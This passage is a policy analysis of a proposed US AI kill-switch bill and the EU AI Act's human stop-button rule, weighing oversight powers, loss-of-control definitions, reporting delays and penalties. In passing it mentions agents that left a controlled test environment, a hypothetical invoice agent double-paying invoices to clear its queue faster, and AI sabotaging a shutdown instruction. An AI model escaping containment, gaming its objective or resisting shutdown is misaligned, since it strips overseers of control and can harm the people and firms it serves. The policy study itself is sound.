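The sponsors argue that AI now acts as well as answers questions, and that the government needs clear authority to stop a dangerous system. In Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they stress that companies must be technically able to slow or stop their most powerful systems. The suspension of Fable 5 supports their case for a clear procedure. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

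The bill would provide some of that process, including court review and a report to Congress. But it probably would not have governed the June order, because the government was worried about people bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and the bill's definitions mainly cover an AI acting against the wishes of its developer or operator. The bill also leaves export controls in place, so a future administration could still use them and avoid the new procedure.

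Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that officials were "far more likely" to use the power in the wrong ways or create unforeseen problems (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). The text does limit the power, since the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the action must be proportionate.

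The definition of loss of control is a much weaker limit, because it requires no harm. If the invoice agent ran on a covered model and began paying invoices twice to empty its queue faster, it would be pursuing a goal the firm never intended, which, read literally, is a covered incident. Proportionality should rule out shutting down the whole model over it, but a company that contested a shutdown order would have to comply while it appealed. The Secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so the thresholds could change without a new law. The critics are right to ask for tighter wording here.

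Thierer also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", where companies meet the legal standard and stop there. Reason compares the bill with the approvals and paperwork that it blames for the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States. The comparison is weak because the bill doesn't require approval before a company releases a model. Thierer's warning is plausible, but he offers no evidence that companies would do less than they do now.

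The text partly supports that warning. It requires companies to maintain a shutdown capability but doesn't itself require drills, and the shutdown standards the government must publish are voluntary. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A provider whose switch failed in an emergency might therefore escape a penalty by repairing it afterwards. Cloudflare's kill switch worked several times before it caused an outage, so a rule requiring regular tests would be more useful than one that only requires having a switch.

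The third objection is that the government could hardly use the emergency power in time. It applies only after the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, and a company has up to 15 days to report one. At 5 calls a second, an agent could make almost 6.5 million calls in 15 days. Some triggers, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction, could occur before serious harm, but somebody would still have to notice them before the government could act.

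An order also affects only what the company controls. It could stop the model from answering requests, but it would not cancel payments already at a bank or shut down copies that other people run. The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it, because the breach began in a test, as Anadolu Agency points out. The government could argue that the test ended once the agents left their controlled environment. Even then, the bill might not cover one of the models, which was still unreleased, because it applies to systems that a company makes available to others.

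Requiring providers to build a shutdown capability therefore seems more useful than letting officials order its use. A provider that can already suspend one account or one pattern of use can respond within minutes, without waiting for three officials to confer. It could also carry out a narrow order without cutting off everyone else, which Anthropic was unable to do in June. The fines give large companies a strong reason to obey, since at $20 million a day they would total $500 million, the bill's revenue threshold, in 25 days.

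### The person at the stop button in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the people who oversee a high-risk AI system in use the power to stop it. High-risk systems include those that assess job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state.

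A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The invoice agent would probably not qualify as high-risk, because paying suppliers isn't on the list.

An employee who sees a system go wrong can act sooner than a government department that must first be notified. But a stop button is useful only if the employee has the authority to press it and someone can take over the work. Article 14 requires a safe state for the AI system but doesn't require a minimum level of service for the people who depend on it. For example, a system that ranks applications for emergency housing could halt safely while every family that applied is left waiting.
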